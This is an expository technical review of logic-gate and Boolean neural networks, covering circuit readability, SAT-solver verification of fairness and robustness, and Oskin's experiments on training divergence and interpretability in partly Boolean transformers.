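Some designs produce rules in a more familiar form from the start. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks of AND, OR and NOT operations that take the form of IF-THEN rules, and applies them to medical and industrial data.

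Simplification also shrinks large circuits, but often not enough for a person to read them. In An and colleagues' 100-layer image classifier, nearly nine in ten gates only copy a bit. Replacing them with wires would still leave about 140,000 gates.

### 336 gates for a one-sentence rule

A circuit can be hard to read even when its function is simple. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. The rule depends on nine bits, so there are only 512 possible inputs. Miotti and colleagues trained a network on all 512, and it learned the rule perfectly. It had 3,199 gates, of which 336 did something other than copy a bit.

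The same rule needs only 26 gates if a person designs the circuit. The main components are adders. A full adder takes three bits and writes the number of ones as a two-digit binary number, using five gates. A half adder does the same for two bits, using two gates. The circuit works as follows:

1. Split the eight neighbours into groups of three, three and two, and add up each group (12 gates).
2. Add the last digits of the three results (5 gates). This leaves one final digit, worth 1, and four carried digits, each worth 2.
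3. Test whether exactly one of the carried digits is 1 (7 gates). If so, two or three neighbours are alive.
4. Output 1 if this test succeeds and either the final digit or the cell itself is 1 (2 gates).

With two live neighbours, the final digit is 0, so the cell must already be alive to be alive in the next step. With three, the digit is 1, so the cell's own state doesn't matter.

The trained circuit has about 13 times as many gates as this one and computes the same function. The smaller circuit is easier to understand partly because of its size, but mostly because groups of its gates perform familiar operations. A reader who recognizes an adder can treat its five gates as one unit. Miotti and colleagues published a diagram of the 336-gate circuit but didn't say what its parts do.

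Miotti and colleagues also trained one circuit to grow the outline of a lizard and another to draw a grid of coloured stripes. Not counting copies, the lizard circuit has 577 gates, more than the 400 pixels in its picture, and the stripe circuit has 465. The researchers suggest that circuits grow with the complexity of the pattern, and they report that larger tasks remain difficult because training is numerically unstable and needs extensive tuning.

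### Does exact logic help with millions of gates?

Supporters of logic-gate networks argue that sparse, exact connections make causes much easier to trace. Each gate has two inputs, whereas a unit in an ordinary network may have thousands. A gate-by-gate account of a circuit is also complete, while explanations of ordinary networks tend to be approximate and could miss something important the network is doing.

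Sceptics reply that nobody can follow millions of gates any better than millions of weights. Either way, a person needs higher-level concepts such as "edge" or "wheel", which gates don't supply. An explanation that uses such concepts may again be only approximate. For example, "These 5,000 gates detect wheels" could be mostly right but miss cases in which the gates do something else.

One proposal for building language models out of logic restricts the weights of a recurrent network to −1, 0 and +1 and the activations to bits, so that adders and comparators can replace all the arithmetic. Supporters expect many weights to be zero and hope that simplification will split the rest into mostly independent modules, which people could study separately. They present this as a hunch and expect such a model to be difficult to build and interpret.

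This conversion can also make a network harder to read. Counting the ones among 1,000 bits takes about 5,000 gates. A reader can quickly understand "count these bits and compare the total with 400", but would need a long time to recognize that operation from the gates. Simplification can remove few gates from a well-designed adder whose inputs are all different.

The two sides also disagree about how many units a network of bits would need. Ordinary networks can store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units. Sceptics expect this to work less well with bits, so they think a competitive network would need many more units. Some supporters would welcome the extra units, since each would do fewer things and be easier to name.

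No published study appears to have measured how well people understand a logic-gate network compared with an ordinary network of equal accuracy. The existing evidence, which consists of gate counts and a few worked examples, suggests that people can read small circuits with named inputs. The Game of Life circuit is harder to read, because its 336 gates compute the rule exactly but obscure it, even though the rule fits in one sentence. A program that found adders and other familiar parts inside trained circuits could make them readable, but simplifying the circuits isn't enough.

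### What a solver can prove

Exact logic has a clearer advantage when the aim is to prove something about a network. The satisfiability (SAT) solvers from the previous section can also check a finished circuit, which is easy to turn into a logical formula. The gate c = a AND b, for example, becomes three conditions that must all hold:

- NOT c OR a
- NOT c OR b
- c OR NOT a OR NOT b

The first two conditions make a and b both 1 whenever c is 1, and the third makes c equal to 1 whenever a and b are both 1. Each gate adds only a few such conditions, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates.

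To check whether two circuits are equivalent, an engineer connects them to the same inputs, applies XOR to their outputs and uses the solver to determine whether the result can ever be 1. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that this gives a proof or a counterexample rather than a statistical estimate. For example, given the thermometer encoding, a solver can prove that "A AND NOT B" and XOR are interchangeable in the mid-grey detector from the first section.

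The difficulty is that a proof can take a long time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) cites a classic result that verifying a neural network is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem for which no known method is fast in every case. In practice, good search strategies let solvers handle even some very large formulas, according to *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026).

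Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, applied a solver to trained logic-gate networks. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and predicted outcomes such as income, credit risk and law-school results. One of the properties they tested was fairness, which they defined for every possible pair of people rather than for a sample. If two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity, and the network is confident about one of them, it must give both the same prediction. In symbols, for all inputs x and x′ that differ only in that attribute,

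conf(x) > κ implies f(x) = f(x′)

where f is the predicted class, κ is a chosen threshold and conf is the winning class's share of all the votes. With 60 votes for one class and 20 for the other, the confidence is 0.75.

The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and can be satisfied only by a pair that breaks the rule. If no such pair exists, the network is fair above the confidence level κ. Kresse and colleagues repeated the check at different values of κ to find the lowest one at which the proof succeeds.

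The table compares their run times with those in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), which converted ordinary neural networks into circuits and used a solver to test how robust they were to changes in the input.

| Circuit | Size | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records), logic-gate network | 3 layers of 300 gates | one fairness query | under 10 seconds |
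| German Credit, logic-gate network | 3 layers of 50 gates | one fairness query | under 10 seconds |
| German Credit, logic-gate network | 3 layers of more than 100 gates | lowest fair threshold | almost always over 8 hours |
| Converted neural networks | 1,595 to 5,536 gates | robustness | 53 minutes to 3 hours |
| Converted neural networks | 37,474 to 57,511 gates | robustness | over 10 hours |

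Proof time depends on more than circuit size. The smallest converted circuit took about two hours, while one with more than twice as many gates took 53 minutes. In the logic-gate networks, adding gates to the output layer slowed the solver much more than adding them to earlier layers. The solver has to compare vote counts, which Kresse and colleagues encode by sorting the output bits of each class. This final counting therefore seems to be a larger obstacle than the learned logic before it. More numerical features also seemed to slow the proofs.

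Kresse and colleagues argue that logic-gate networks are easier to verify than ordinary ones, but they don't compare the two directly. They cite an earlier study of ordinary networks with similar accuracy on two of the same datasets, in which direct encoding could verify only one network within three days. They left out another group's reported times of under a minute for most ordinary networks because they couldn't reproduce those results.

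Their largest network has about 900 gates, compared with 61 million in the best CIFAR-10 network. Size also limits other approaches. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) put the limit of SAT-based methods at about 20,000 neurons. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) converted each neuron of a binary network into a form that allows fast answers, but the combined circuit didn't necessarily allow them. Exact logic therefore makes a proof possible in principle at any size, but not always in a useful amount of time.

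### A proof is not an explanation

A proof shows only that a network has the property someone chose to check. For example, a network that rejects every loan application passes the fairness test because it treats men and women identically. A network that ignores gender but uses a closely related attribute, such as occupation, can also pass.

A robustness guarantee can also be true without covering any predictions. Kresse and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions stay the same when each numerical feature moves by a few steps. For one income dataset, with shifts of four or five steps, they proved that this held for all predictions above a certain confidence threshold, but no valid input could produce a prediction that confident.

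A useful proof about a network may not explain how the network works. For a German Credit network with 50 gates per layer, a proof shows that changing only the applicant's age never changes the prediction, at any level of confidence. The random wiring may have given the age bits no route to the output, or the age bits may reach later gates and cancel out, as in "(A XOR age) XOR age", which always equals A. The proof is the same in both cases, so only examining the circuit could distinguish them.

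*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measured this kind of variation in 30 small recurrent networks. All of them learned to report with 100% accuracy whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd. The researchers replaced the values of selected units with values from another input to find the smallest group that carried the answer at least 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These were ordinary networks, but two logic circuits can also have the same truth table and different wiring.

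*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. A solver can check a proposed translation, though it can't choose one. Suppose someone suspects that a group of gates in the 336-gate circuit counts live neighbours. A solver can compare that group with an adder on all 512 inputs and either confirm the match or return an input on which they differ. For an ordinary network, such a check would usually cover only a sample of inputs or allow some error.

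## Why does training diverge when a transformer's feed-forward layers are fully Boolean?

Nobody has established the cause. In June 2026 Oskin trained small language models in which logical units replaced part or all of every feed-forward layer. Models in which these units made up no more than half of each layer finished training. The model in which they made up the whole layer trained normally for thousands of steps, and then its loss shot up at around step 16,000. Oskin suspects that the sigmoids inside the units saturate. But saturation alone would normally stall learning, and his later papers report results that don't fit his explanation well. Those papers also raise doubts about whether every run he stopped was diverging.

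### Fuzzy gates with real weights

"Boolean" is a loose name for these layers, because none of their units is a hard gate. From the vector x at one token position, the layer computes two lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

A = σ(W_a x)

B = σ(W_b x)

Each pair of entries gives the two hidden values introduced in the first section, AB ("A and B") and A(1 − B) ("A and not B"). If A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, these values are 0.18 and 0.72. As in an ordinary feed-forward layer, W_o turns the hidden values into the layer's output.

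The three matrices hold ordinary decimal weights, and the finished model still computes with decimals. Each unit's operation is fixed, so there is no selection among sixteen gates during training and no hardening step afterward. Gradient descent learns only what A and B respond to and what each unit writes to the residual stream.

To compare models fairly, Oskin kept the number of parameters constant. A GELU unit needs one row of input weights and one column of output weights, while a logical pair needs two of each, so one pair costs as much as two GELU units. In general, a layer whose ordinary version has d_ff hidden units, and which keeps g of them as GELU units, has room for

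m = (2·d_ff − 2g) / (2 + k)

pairs, where k is the number of operations computed from each pair. Here d_ff is 3,072 and k is 2. Oskin's main model keeps 2,304 GELU units per layer and adds 384 pairs, which is a Boolean fraction of 25%. A layer with no GELU units has 1,536 pairs.

In the hybrid layers, the output weights of the logical units start at zero, so the model begins as a slightly narrower ordinary transformer. The logical units contribute only as training moves those weights away from zero. Oskin also rescales the two groups of units so that bounded logical values and unbounded GELU values reach W_o at similar scales. He included the GELU units to give the gradient a path that doesn't saturate.

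### Where training broke down

Every model in the sweep had 12 layers and about 125 million parameters. Oskin trained each one on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for one epoch of 272,687 steps (about 8.9 billion tokens). He ran each setting with a single random seed.

| Boolean fraction | GELU units per layer | Outcome | Share of the epoch completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,304 | finished | 100% |
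| 50% | 1,536 | finished | 100% |
| 75% | 768 | failed near step 136,000 | 50% |
| 90% | about 307 | failed near step 24,000 | 9% |
| 95% | about 154 | failed near step 32,000 | 12% |
| 100% | 0 | failed near step 16,000 | 6% |

The 25% model ended with a perplexity of 19.1, against 19.0 for the ordinary transformer. The 50% model also finished training, but with a noticeably worse perplexity of 21.6. Above 50%, models with more logical units generally failed earlier. The 95% model lasted about 8,000 steps longer than the 90% model, a difference Oskin attributes to variation between runs.

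A run can also look healthy shortly before it fails, as the 75% model did at step 123,000, when its perplexity was about 38.

In another run, Oskin put logical units in the first layer only, and training failed at step 202,000. By then the learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, so training can fail without a high learning rate. He doesn't state what fraction of that layer was Boolean, but even at 100%, the logical units would have taken up only a twelfth of the model's total feed-forward budget, less than in the 25% model, which finished training. The Boolean fraction within a layer therefore seems to matter more than the fraction across the whole model.

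### Were these runs really diverging?

Oskin declared a run divergent if its perplexity exceeded 100 at any single step after the first 15,000, and a program then stopped the run. The fully Boolean model failed only about 1,000 steps after this check began, so its trouble may have started earlier.

He used the instantaneous value because the running average barely changed when training failed. When the 75% model failed, its perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within one logging window of 250 steps, while the average since the start of the epoch rose only from 92 to 94. By step 136,000 that average covers 544 windows, so one window at 305 can raise it by less than half a point. The 2-point rise suggests that perplexity stayed high for several windows or went far above 305 between readings.

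Under this criterion, one bad reading ends the run, whereas divergence means a lasting rise. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, a follow-up from July, reports that healthy runs with bounded units also exceed 100. In runs that ended at a perplexity of about 31, between 1% and 2% of logging windows were above 100, and isolated ones reached about 6,000, without moving the running average. The automatic check stopped one run at step 261,750, 96% of the way through training, because of a single window at 705. The same model finished training with a looser limit. He concludes that a rising running average is the reliable sign of divergence.

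By that standard, some of the June failures could be false alarms. If 1% to 2% of the 250-step windows produce a harmless spike at random, a limit of 100 would stop a healthy run, on average, 12,500 to 25,000 steps after the check begins. The 90% and 95% models stopped about 9,000 and 17,000 steps after the check began.

The comparison is imperfect because the July models, unlike the June ones, had extra penalties that push A and B towards 0 or 1, which probably makes harmless spikes more common. Oskin also counts one fully Boolean feed-forward layer from the July experiments among his genuine divergences. But the published figures for the June sweep aren't enough to tell whether more logical units lead to earlier divergence or only to more frequent spikes. Repeating that sweep with a looser limit would show which is true.

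### Two remedies that only delayed the failure

Oskin first considered the size of what the layer adds to the residual stream. The hidden values can't exceed 1, but W_o can grow without limit, and a single oversized addition could upset every later layer. He tried two changes to the fully Boolean model:

- A linear bypass, which adds a path with no sigmoid alongside the logical units, delayed the failure from step 16,500 to step 69,000.
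- Rescaling the layer's output to a fixed size, however large W_o became, delayed it to step 19,000.

If oversized additions were the cause, fixing their size should have prevented the failure. The 2,500-step delay is smaller than the difference between the 90% and 95% models, so the rescaling may have had no effect. However, rescaling doesn't control the direction of the output, and a sudden change of direction could also disrupt later layers.

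The bypass made a much bigger difference, which suggests that the lack of an unsaturated path matters. But the bypass also lets the layer compute something useful when its logical units don't, and this could have delayed the failure instead.

### Would saturation cause a stall or a spike?

Oskin's explanation, which he calls plausible but unverified, starts from two measurements. During training, the rows of W_a grew to two to four times their initial size, and about half of the values of A and B ended up near 0 or 1. These measurements appear to come from the 25% model, which trained without trouble, so this much saturation doesn't by itself prevent stable training.

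Write a and b for the numbers that enter the two sigmoids. The slope of AB with respect to a is

A(1 − A) · B

The factor A(1 − A) is the sigmoid's slope, which falls from 0.25 at a = 0 to 0.0025 at a = 6, so a saturated unit receives almost no gradient.

B looks like a second danger, since the slope also vanishes when B is near 0. But A(1 − B) uses the same A, and its slope contains 1 − B instead. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the slopes of the loss with respect to the two outputs, the total signal reaching a is

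A(1 − A) · [B·δ₁ + (1 − B)·δ₂]

The bracket is a weighted average of δ₁ and δ₂, so B can't block the signal to a merely by being 0 or 1. The signal reaching b is more fragile:

A · B(1 − B) · (δ₁ − δ₂)

This is close to zero whenever A is close to 0, even if B isn't saturated.

All of these slopes are small, and small slopes usually make a network stop improving, as in the deep logic-gate networks described earlier. A transformer is partly protected from this because the gradient can reach early layers through the residual stream even when the logical units pass no gradient back.

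One of Oskin's later experiments shows widespread saturation without a spike. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin added a crispness penalty, the average of v(1 − v) over the values v of A and B, to push them towards 0 or 1. If a value has mean μ and variance var across tokens, the penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − var

The penalty is zero for a value that is 0 on half the tokens and 1 on the other half (μ = 0.5, var = 0.25), but it is also zero for a value that is 0 on every token. Gradient descent turned many units into such constants, and they stalled there because a saturated sigmoid gives almost no gradient. Training didn't diverge, but the model finished with a perplexity of 23.2, worse than the 20.1 reached after Oskin fixed the problem.

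### How small slopes could still lead to a spike

Large weights make a sigmoid flat in most places and steep in a narrow band. Take a unit with one input x and one weight w, so that A = σ(wx). Its slope with respect to x is w · A(1 − A):

| Weight w | Slope at x = 0 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0013 |

Oskin measured up to a fourfold increase in the weight. A fourfold increase makes the slope four times as large at the centre and about 80 times smaller at x = 2. Most tokens then contribute almost no gradient, while a few contribute a large one. Small changes in the input can also flip a unit between 0 and 1. If many units flip on the same batch, the loss can jump before any weight has changed. Oskin attributes the harmless spikes, which disappear on later batches, to this flipping.

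A lasting rise needs another cause, such as a bad update to the weights, which the optimizer could produce. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, written √v here, so weights that have long received tiny gradients become very sensitive to larger ones. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes training runs whose loss falls steadily and then spikes, and notes that Adam can have trouble converging even on simple quadratic problems with very small learning rates.

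A quadratic loss ½Hw² shows how this can happen. Its gradient is Hw, where H is the curvature. Without momentum, each step multiplies w by

1 − ηH/√v

where η is the learning rate. The weight approaches the minimum only while ηH/√v is below 2. As it gets closer, its gradients shrink and √v shrinks with them, until the limit is passed and each step overshoots by more than the last. The value of √v at that point is proportional to η, which agrees with the experiments in the 2025 paper.

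Saturated units could be prone to this, because their tiny gradients make √v small, but the 2025 paper doesn't test logical layers. Oskin's settings also limit one version of the effect. His Adam keeps 95% of the old estimate v at each step, rather than the common default of 99.9%, so v adjusts quickly to a large gradient. If a steady large gradient follows a long run of tiny ones, each weight moves by at most about 1.1 times the learning rate per step, whereas with the default it could move by more than six times the learning rate.

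Steps of that size can still add up. A row of W_a has 768 weights, and the peak learning rate is 0.0003. If every weight in the row moves by that amount in the direction that raises a, and the entries of x are about 1 in size, then a rises by about 0.23 in one step and by more than 2 in ten steps. A rise of 2 is enough to flip a unit that started near the centre of its sigmoid. Ordinary gradients are noisy and partly cancel from step to step, so only an unusually consistent gradient would produce such a shift.

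### Which experiment would decide?

The fully Boolean model fails after only 6% of an epoch, so testing these explanations should take fairly little compute. A simple first test is to save the weights at every step near the failure, then compare the failing batch's loss under the latest weights with its loss under weights from a few hundred steps earlier. If the loss is already high with the earlier weights, something about the batch flipped the units. If it is high only with the latest weights, recent updates caused the failure.

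The next test would restart several copies of the model from the same checkpoint, shortly before the failure, and change one thing in each:

- Rescale W_a and W_b to keep a and b between −3 and 3, where the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.045. If saturation is the cause, this copy should survive.
- Leave the sigmoids alone but stop √v from falling below a set value. If this copy survives with its units still saturated, the optimizer is a necessary part of the cause.
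- Change only the order of the data, and let the run continue after its perplexity passes 100. This would show whether the failure recurs and whether the loss recovers.

Of Oskin's two remedies, the bypass went around the saturated units and the rescaling acted on their combined output, so neither acted directly on saturation or on Adam. A result from any of these copies would also need repeating with other random seeds, because the failure times seem to vary so much.

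### A similar failure in attention

The July experiments produced a clearer case of divergence, this time in attention. A bounded attention head passes its values through a sigmoid, v = σ(W_v x), while an ordinary head leaves them unlimited. The feed-forward layers in these models were ordinary ones. Oskin varied how many of the twelve heads in each layer were bounded:

| Bounded heads | Ordinary heads | Outcome |
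|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | finished |
| 9 | 3 | diverged |
| 12 | 0 | finished |

The model with nine bounded heads failed with both 4 and 12 layers. In the 12-layer run, the running average of perplexity rose from about 85 at step 16,000 to 230 at step 30,250, when the automatic check stopped the run. The instantaneous perplexity stayed in the hundreds or thousands, so the rise wasn't due to an isolated spike.

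Oskin's explanation is that bounded heads can't write large values, so the three ordinary heads have to. He found that when training stopped, 68%, 99% and 79% of the bounded values in the third, fourth and fifth layers were saturated, meaning within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The ordinary heads in the third and fourth layers were adding vectors of size 441 and 523 to the residual stream, compared with about 3 for the bounded heads. In the second half of the network, where far fewer values were saturated, the ordinary heads wrote only three to five times as much as the bounded ones.

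He describes a feedback loop in which large additions to the residual stream increase the inputs to the sigmoids, which saturate. The bounded heads then stop learning, so the model relies more on the ordinary heads, and their additions grow further. In this account, saturation leads to a blow-up because the ordinary heads have no upper limit on their output.

The evidence for the loop comes from one snapshot, about 14,000 steps after the perplexity began to rise. As Oskin acknowledges, the parts of the loop had been reinforcing one another by then, so the snapshot can't show what started it. A different kind of bounded head, which computes AB and A(1 − B), trained successfully with the same nine-to-three split, so a small group of ordinary heads is not enough to cause the failure.

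Oskin considers the attention failure the same class of instability as the feed-forward failure. However, removing every ordinary head avoided the failure in attention, whereas removing every GELU unit from the feed-forward layers led to the earliest failure of all, even though that model has no small group of GELU units to overload.

The loop could still apply if it runs between layers of different kinds. In the fully Boolean feed-forward model, the attention heads are ordinary and write to the same residual stream, so they might become overloaded. Likewise, the model with twelve bounded heads still had GELU units in its feed-forward layers that could carry large values. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be straightforward to measure the size of each head's additions shortly before the feed-forward failure.

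### Letting each unit choose its own mixture

The July papers also changed how the logical units train. To stop the crispness penalty from producing constants, Oskin added a variance floor, which penalizes each value of A or B by

max(0, 1 − var/0.003)

A unit that responds to only 1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.0099, so it incurs no penalty, while a unit with constant output incurs the full penalty. The floor has to be applied from the first step because a saturated unit recovers very slowly. It lowered perplexity from 23.2 to 20.1. The floor repairs stalled units, but Oskin didn't test whether it stops the divergence.

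He then replaced the reserved block of GELU units with a choice made separately for each unit:

output = α · (logical operation) + (1 − α) · GELU(a)

The trainable number α lies between 0 and 1 and starts at about 0.9. An optional penalty on 1 − α, weighted by the size of the unit's output weights, helps keep units logical.

| Penalty on the GELU part | Average α | Smallest α | Units with α above 0.9 |
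|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 9.2% |
| rising from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 19.7% |

No unit became pure GELU in any of these runs, and Oskin concludes that the reserved block is unnecessary. But the layer didn't become fully Boolean either. With no penalty, the average unit fell from 0.9 to about an even mixture. Even with the strongest penalty, about four in five units kept more than 10% of the GELU part.

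Even a small GELU part can supply most of a unit's slope and output. Suppose α = 0.9, B = 0.5 and a = 6. The slope of AB with respect to a is about 0.0012, while the slope of the mixture is about 0.10, nearly all of it from GELU. The GELU part also contributes about 0.6 to the unit's output and the logical part about 0.45, because GELU(6) is about 6 and AB can't exceed 1. So α doesn't measure how much of a unit's output is logical. Oskin's estimate that logical operations carry 87% of the load appears to weight units by their output weights, which wouldn't capture this difference in size.

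The extra slope helps only on the positive side. At a = −6, both the sigmoid and GELU are almost flat, so a unit that has switched off still receives almost no gradient through a.

### Has a fully Boolean layer finished training since?

On small problems, fully Boolean layers trained successfully from the start. Oskin trained stacks of one to four feed-forward layers, with no GELU units and no attention, to detect whether a list of bits had an odd number of ones. A single layer could handle eight bits, while a GELU layer of the same size could handle six. The transformer in Warren's thesis also had logic networks in its feed-forward layers, but it started from a pretrained model.

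The evidence is thin for language models trained from scratch. Oskin trained twelve models that combined logical feed-forward units with logical values in every attention head. All of them finished training, and two continued successfully for a second epoch. He had expected the models in which half the feed-forward units were logical to diverge, but they didn't, which suggests that the 50% setting is fairly stable. None of the twelve had more than 50% logical feed-forward units.

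*Legible-by-Construction* also mentions a stricter, fully Boolean feed-forward layer. Training diverged when the crispness penalty was used together with a sparsity penalty, which pushes values towards 0, but Oskin writes that "its crispness-alone counterpart trains". He gives no perplexity, number of steps or other details for the version that trained.

If that result holds up, it is evidence against saturation being a sufficient cause, because the successful version also had the crispness penalty, which saturates A and B on purpose. Oskin attributes the failure of the other version to that penalty deepening the saturation, but the stated difference between the two versions is the sparsity penalty. The sparsity penalty may do more damage because it switches A off, and the signal to b is multiplied by A. When B is 0.01, the sigmoid factors in that signal multiply to about 0.01 if A is 0.99,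 but only about 0.0001 if A is 0.01.

In the other July paper, Oskin writes that models above roughly half Boolean still diverge and that his new penalties operate below this limit. He reports results, including the perplexity of 20.1, for a 12-layer model he calls "fully-Boolean", but doesn't state how many GELU units it contains. Given the limit, the name probably doesn't mean that its feed-forward layers had no GELU units.

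As of October 2026, the remark about the crispness-only version is therefore the only known claim that a fully Boolean feed-forward layer has finished training in a language model built from scratch, and no figures support it. All the detailed evidence on the divergence appears to come from Oskin's three papers, which use a single seed for nearly every result. An independent group could check the central result without training a full model, since the failure occurs after about 16,000 steps.

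## How much of a language model's computation can be made readable by design?

So far, only a small part of a language model's computation can be made readable by design. Oskin estimates that a person could name what about 2% of the parameters do in one of his fuzzy-logic transformers. His later models score far higher, but on an easier test, which a unit can pass by responding decisively to something even if no one can say what that is. None of the models he analyzes in detail uses logic throughout.

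### Most logical units end up using one input

If B is 0.5 for every token, a pair's two outputs, AB and A(1 − B), both equal A/2. The formula is still written as "A and B", but the unit detects only A.

Oskin searched the 25% Boolean model for pairs that do more than this. He required A to fire on few tokens and B to take both high and low values when A fires. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 pairs met both conditions, almost all in the first layer.

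In the clearest case, A fires on 8.5% of tokens. "A and B" picks out common tokens such as "the" and the comma, while "A and not B" picks out names such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". Other pairs mark sentence boundaries or separate the syntax of computer code from the names in it. But B made hardly any difference in 221 of the 257 active pairs in the first layer. A middle layer had only five active pairs, and B made hardly any difference in those either.

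The logic also seems to decline during training, though the evidence for this is weak. The average of AB in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two epochs, which Oskin interprets as two-operand logic turning into ordinary detection. But the average also falls if A fires less often. After the first epoch, A averaged 0.286 and B averaged 0.484. Their product, 0.138, is close to the measured 0.134 for AB, so the average is little help in judging whether B adds information. The count of strict pairs is better evidence that language training leaves little two-operand logic.

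The same kind of layer behaved differently on parity, the task of detecting an odd number of ones. In 15 runs with seven to nine bits, the share of units doing two-operand logic jumped from 0.006 to 0.475 at the step where the network generalized. Oskin concludes that a network keeps the logic its task rewards, and that predicting the next word rewards very little logic. But the parity networks are also far smaller than the language model, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

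### Does the model depend on its first-layer logic?

An ablation sets the output of some units to zero and measures how much worse the model becomes. Removing the logical units from the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 and the perplexity by about 187, while removing them from any single later layer raised the perplexity by only 1 to 6.

Oskin concludes that the one layer with real two-operand logic is irreplaceable. However, the ablation removes all 384 pairs in the layer, and most of the active ones use only one operand. Removing the clearest logical pair alone changed the loss by less than 0.001. The first layer may also matter a great deal regardless of what its units compute. Oskin's control removed an equal number of random GELU units, but from every layer at once, which raised the loss by 4.63, compared with 5.16 for removing every logical unit.

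Removing a single unit does little damage because many units carry the same information. Oskin therefore removed a whole direction from the first layer's output, the one that separates function words from content words. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, which shows that the model uses the distinction, though it doesn't depend on any one readable unit to do so.

### A small loss in grammar

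BLiMP measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. The 25% Boolean model scored 78.8% after one epoch and 79.0% after two, while the ordinary transformer scored 80.7% and 82.3%. Some of the largest drops involved quantifiers and words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or a question nearby. An explicit "and not" operation evidently doesn't make a model better at negation in grammar.

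Oskin explains the loss by what the parameters buy. The two outputs of a pair always add up to its first operand:

AB + A(1 − B) = A

A pair therefore supplies one standalone feature, A, and one product, AB. Two GELU units use the same resources and supply two independent features. If language needs many features and few products, the logical units are a poor use of those resources.

He also suggests that the units are limited because they combine features of a single position and can't record that a word occurred earlier. This can't explain the gap on its own, because GELU units have the same limitation and attention brings in information from earlier words in both models.

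### Units with a short memory

Oskin nevertheless added a memory to the feed-forward layer, in the form of fuzzy quantifiers. For each token t, a quantifier unit first computes how strongly a feature is present, and then updates two running values:

M_t = σ(W_q x_t)

E_t = max(M_t, γ · E_{t−1})

P_t = (1 − λ) · M_t + λ · P_{t−1}

E means roughly "the feature occurred recently", and P is a running estimate of how common the feature has been. Each unit learns its own γ and λ, both between 0 and 1. E covers only the current token when γ = 0 and every token so far when γ = 1.

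Both numbers started at about 0.99, which gives a half-life of 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life was 1.52 tokens for E and 1.32 for P, and none of the 1,536 units had a γ above 0.97.

Oskin found units in the later layers that respond to one word and make another word that often follows it more likely. One fires on comparatives, with an average M of 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less", and raises the probability of "than". Its average M on "than" itself is only 0.05. Other units connect participles such as "made" with "by", verbs such as "turning" with "into", and "neither" with "nor".

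In "turning them into", M is 0.84 at "turning". With the median half-life, γ is about 0.63, so E is still about 0.53 at "them", where the model has to predict "into". In "rather than", the model predicts "than" at "rather", so M is enough without the memory. Oskin argues that the half-life matches the distance between such words. His evidence is the median over all units and four examples he inspected by hand.

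The quantifiers helped with grammar. The best version, which also learned how strongly each layer should use them, scored 81.0% on BLiMP after one epoch, the same as the ordinary transformer. After two epochs it still scored 81.0%, 1.3 points behind the transformer. A version whose quantifiers had no forgetting scored 79.5% after one epoch. Oskin hasn't yet checked whether the gains are on the constructions where the first model did badly.

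The 2% estimate comes from this model. It counts feed-forward units whose output points towards a recognizable group of words, along with attention heads that follow a simple pattern. These feed-forward units are rare until near the end of the network and make up 25.6% of the units in the last feed-forward layer. Oskin describes the estimate as a floor because it uses a rough automatic measure.

### Readable values in attention

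In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin uses attention heads whose values are bounded by a sigmoid, so each entry of a value, called a channel, can act as a detector for a feature, with 0 meaning "absent" and 1 meaning "present". If a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a token with the feature and 0.3 to one without it, the channel's result is 0.7. An unrestricted output matrix then determines what the head writes to the residual stream.

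Oskin had first tried to make each head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary, so that it would correspond to words. The heads collapsed to a constant output that promoted common words, which lowers the loss without using the text. He concluded that he should restrict what a unit detects but not what it writes, and his later designs follow this rule.

A sigmoid alone doesn't push a channel's values close to 0 or 1, so training adds the previous section's crispness penalty, which pushes them towards 0 or 1, and its sparsity penalty, which pushes them towards 0. Oskin calls these penalties selectivity pressures. If the values were unbounded, halving them all and doubling the output weights would reduce the sparsity penalty without changing the network's output. The sigmoid makes this kind of rescaling harder but doesn't prevent it, as Oskin claims it does. For very negative inputs,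 the sigmoid is nearly an exponential, so lowering every input by 2 divides the values by about seven and preserves their proportions.

The heads that compute AB and A(1 − B) work poorly when trained with both penalties. AB is large only when both operands are large, and pushing each operand towards 0 means they are almost never large at the same time. The crispness penalty alone keeps more of these heads' operands active.

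Oskin calls a channel selective if it meets two conditions on new text:

- Its variance across tokens is at least 0.003.
- More than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

With one penalty, 44% to 62% of the channels in his five designs were selective. With both penalties, the share fell to 38% in one design. The share rose with depth and reached 70% to 95% in the deepest layers.

A channel can meet this criterion without being readable. One that is 1 on one token in 300 and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.0033 and passes, even if the tokens that turn it on have nothing in common. When Oskin looked at the words that most strongly activate a sample of selective channels, about half of the channels made sense. One responds to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians".

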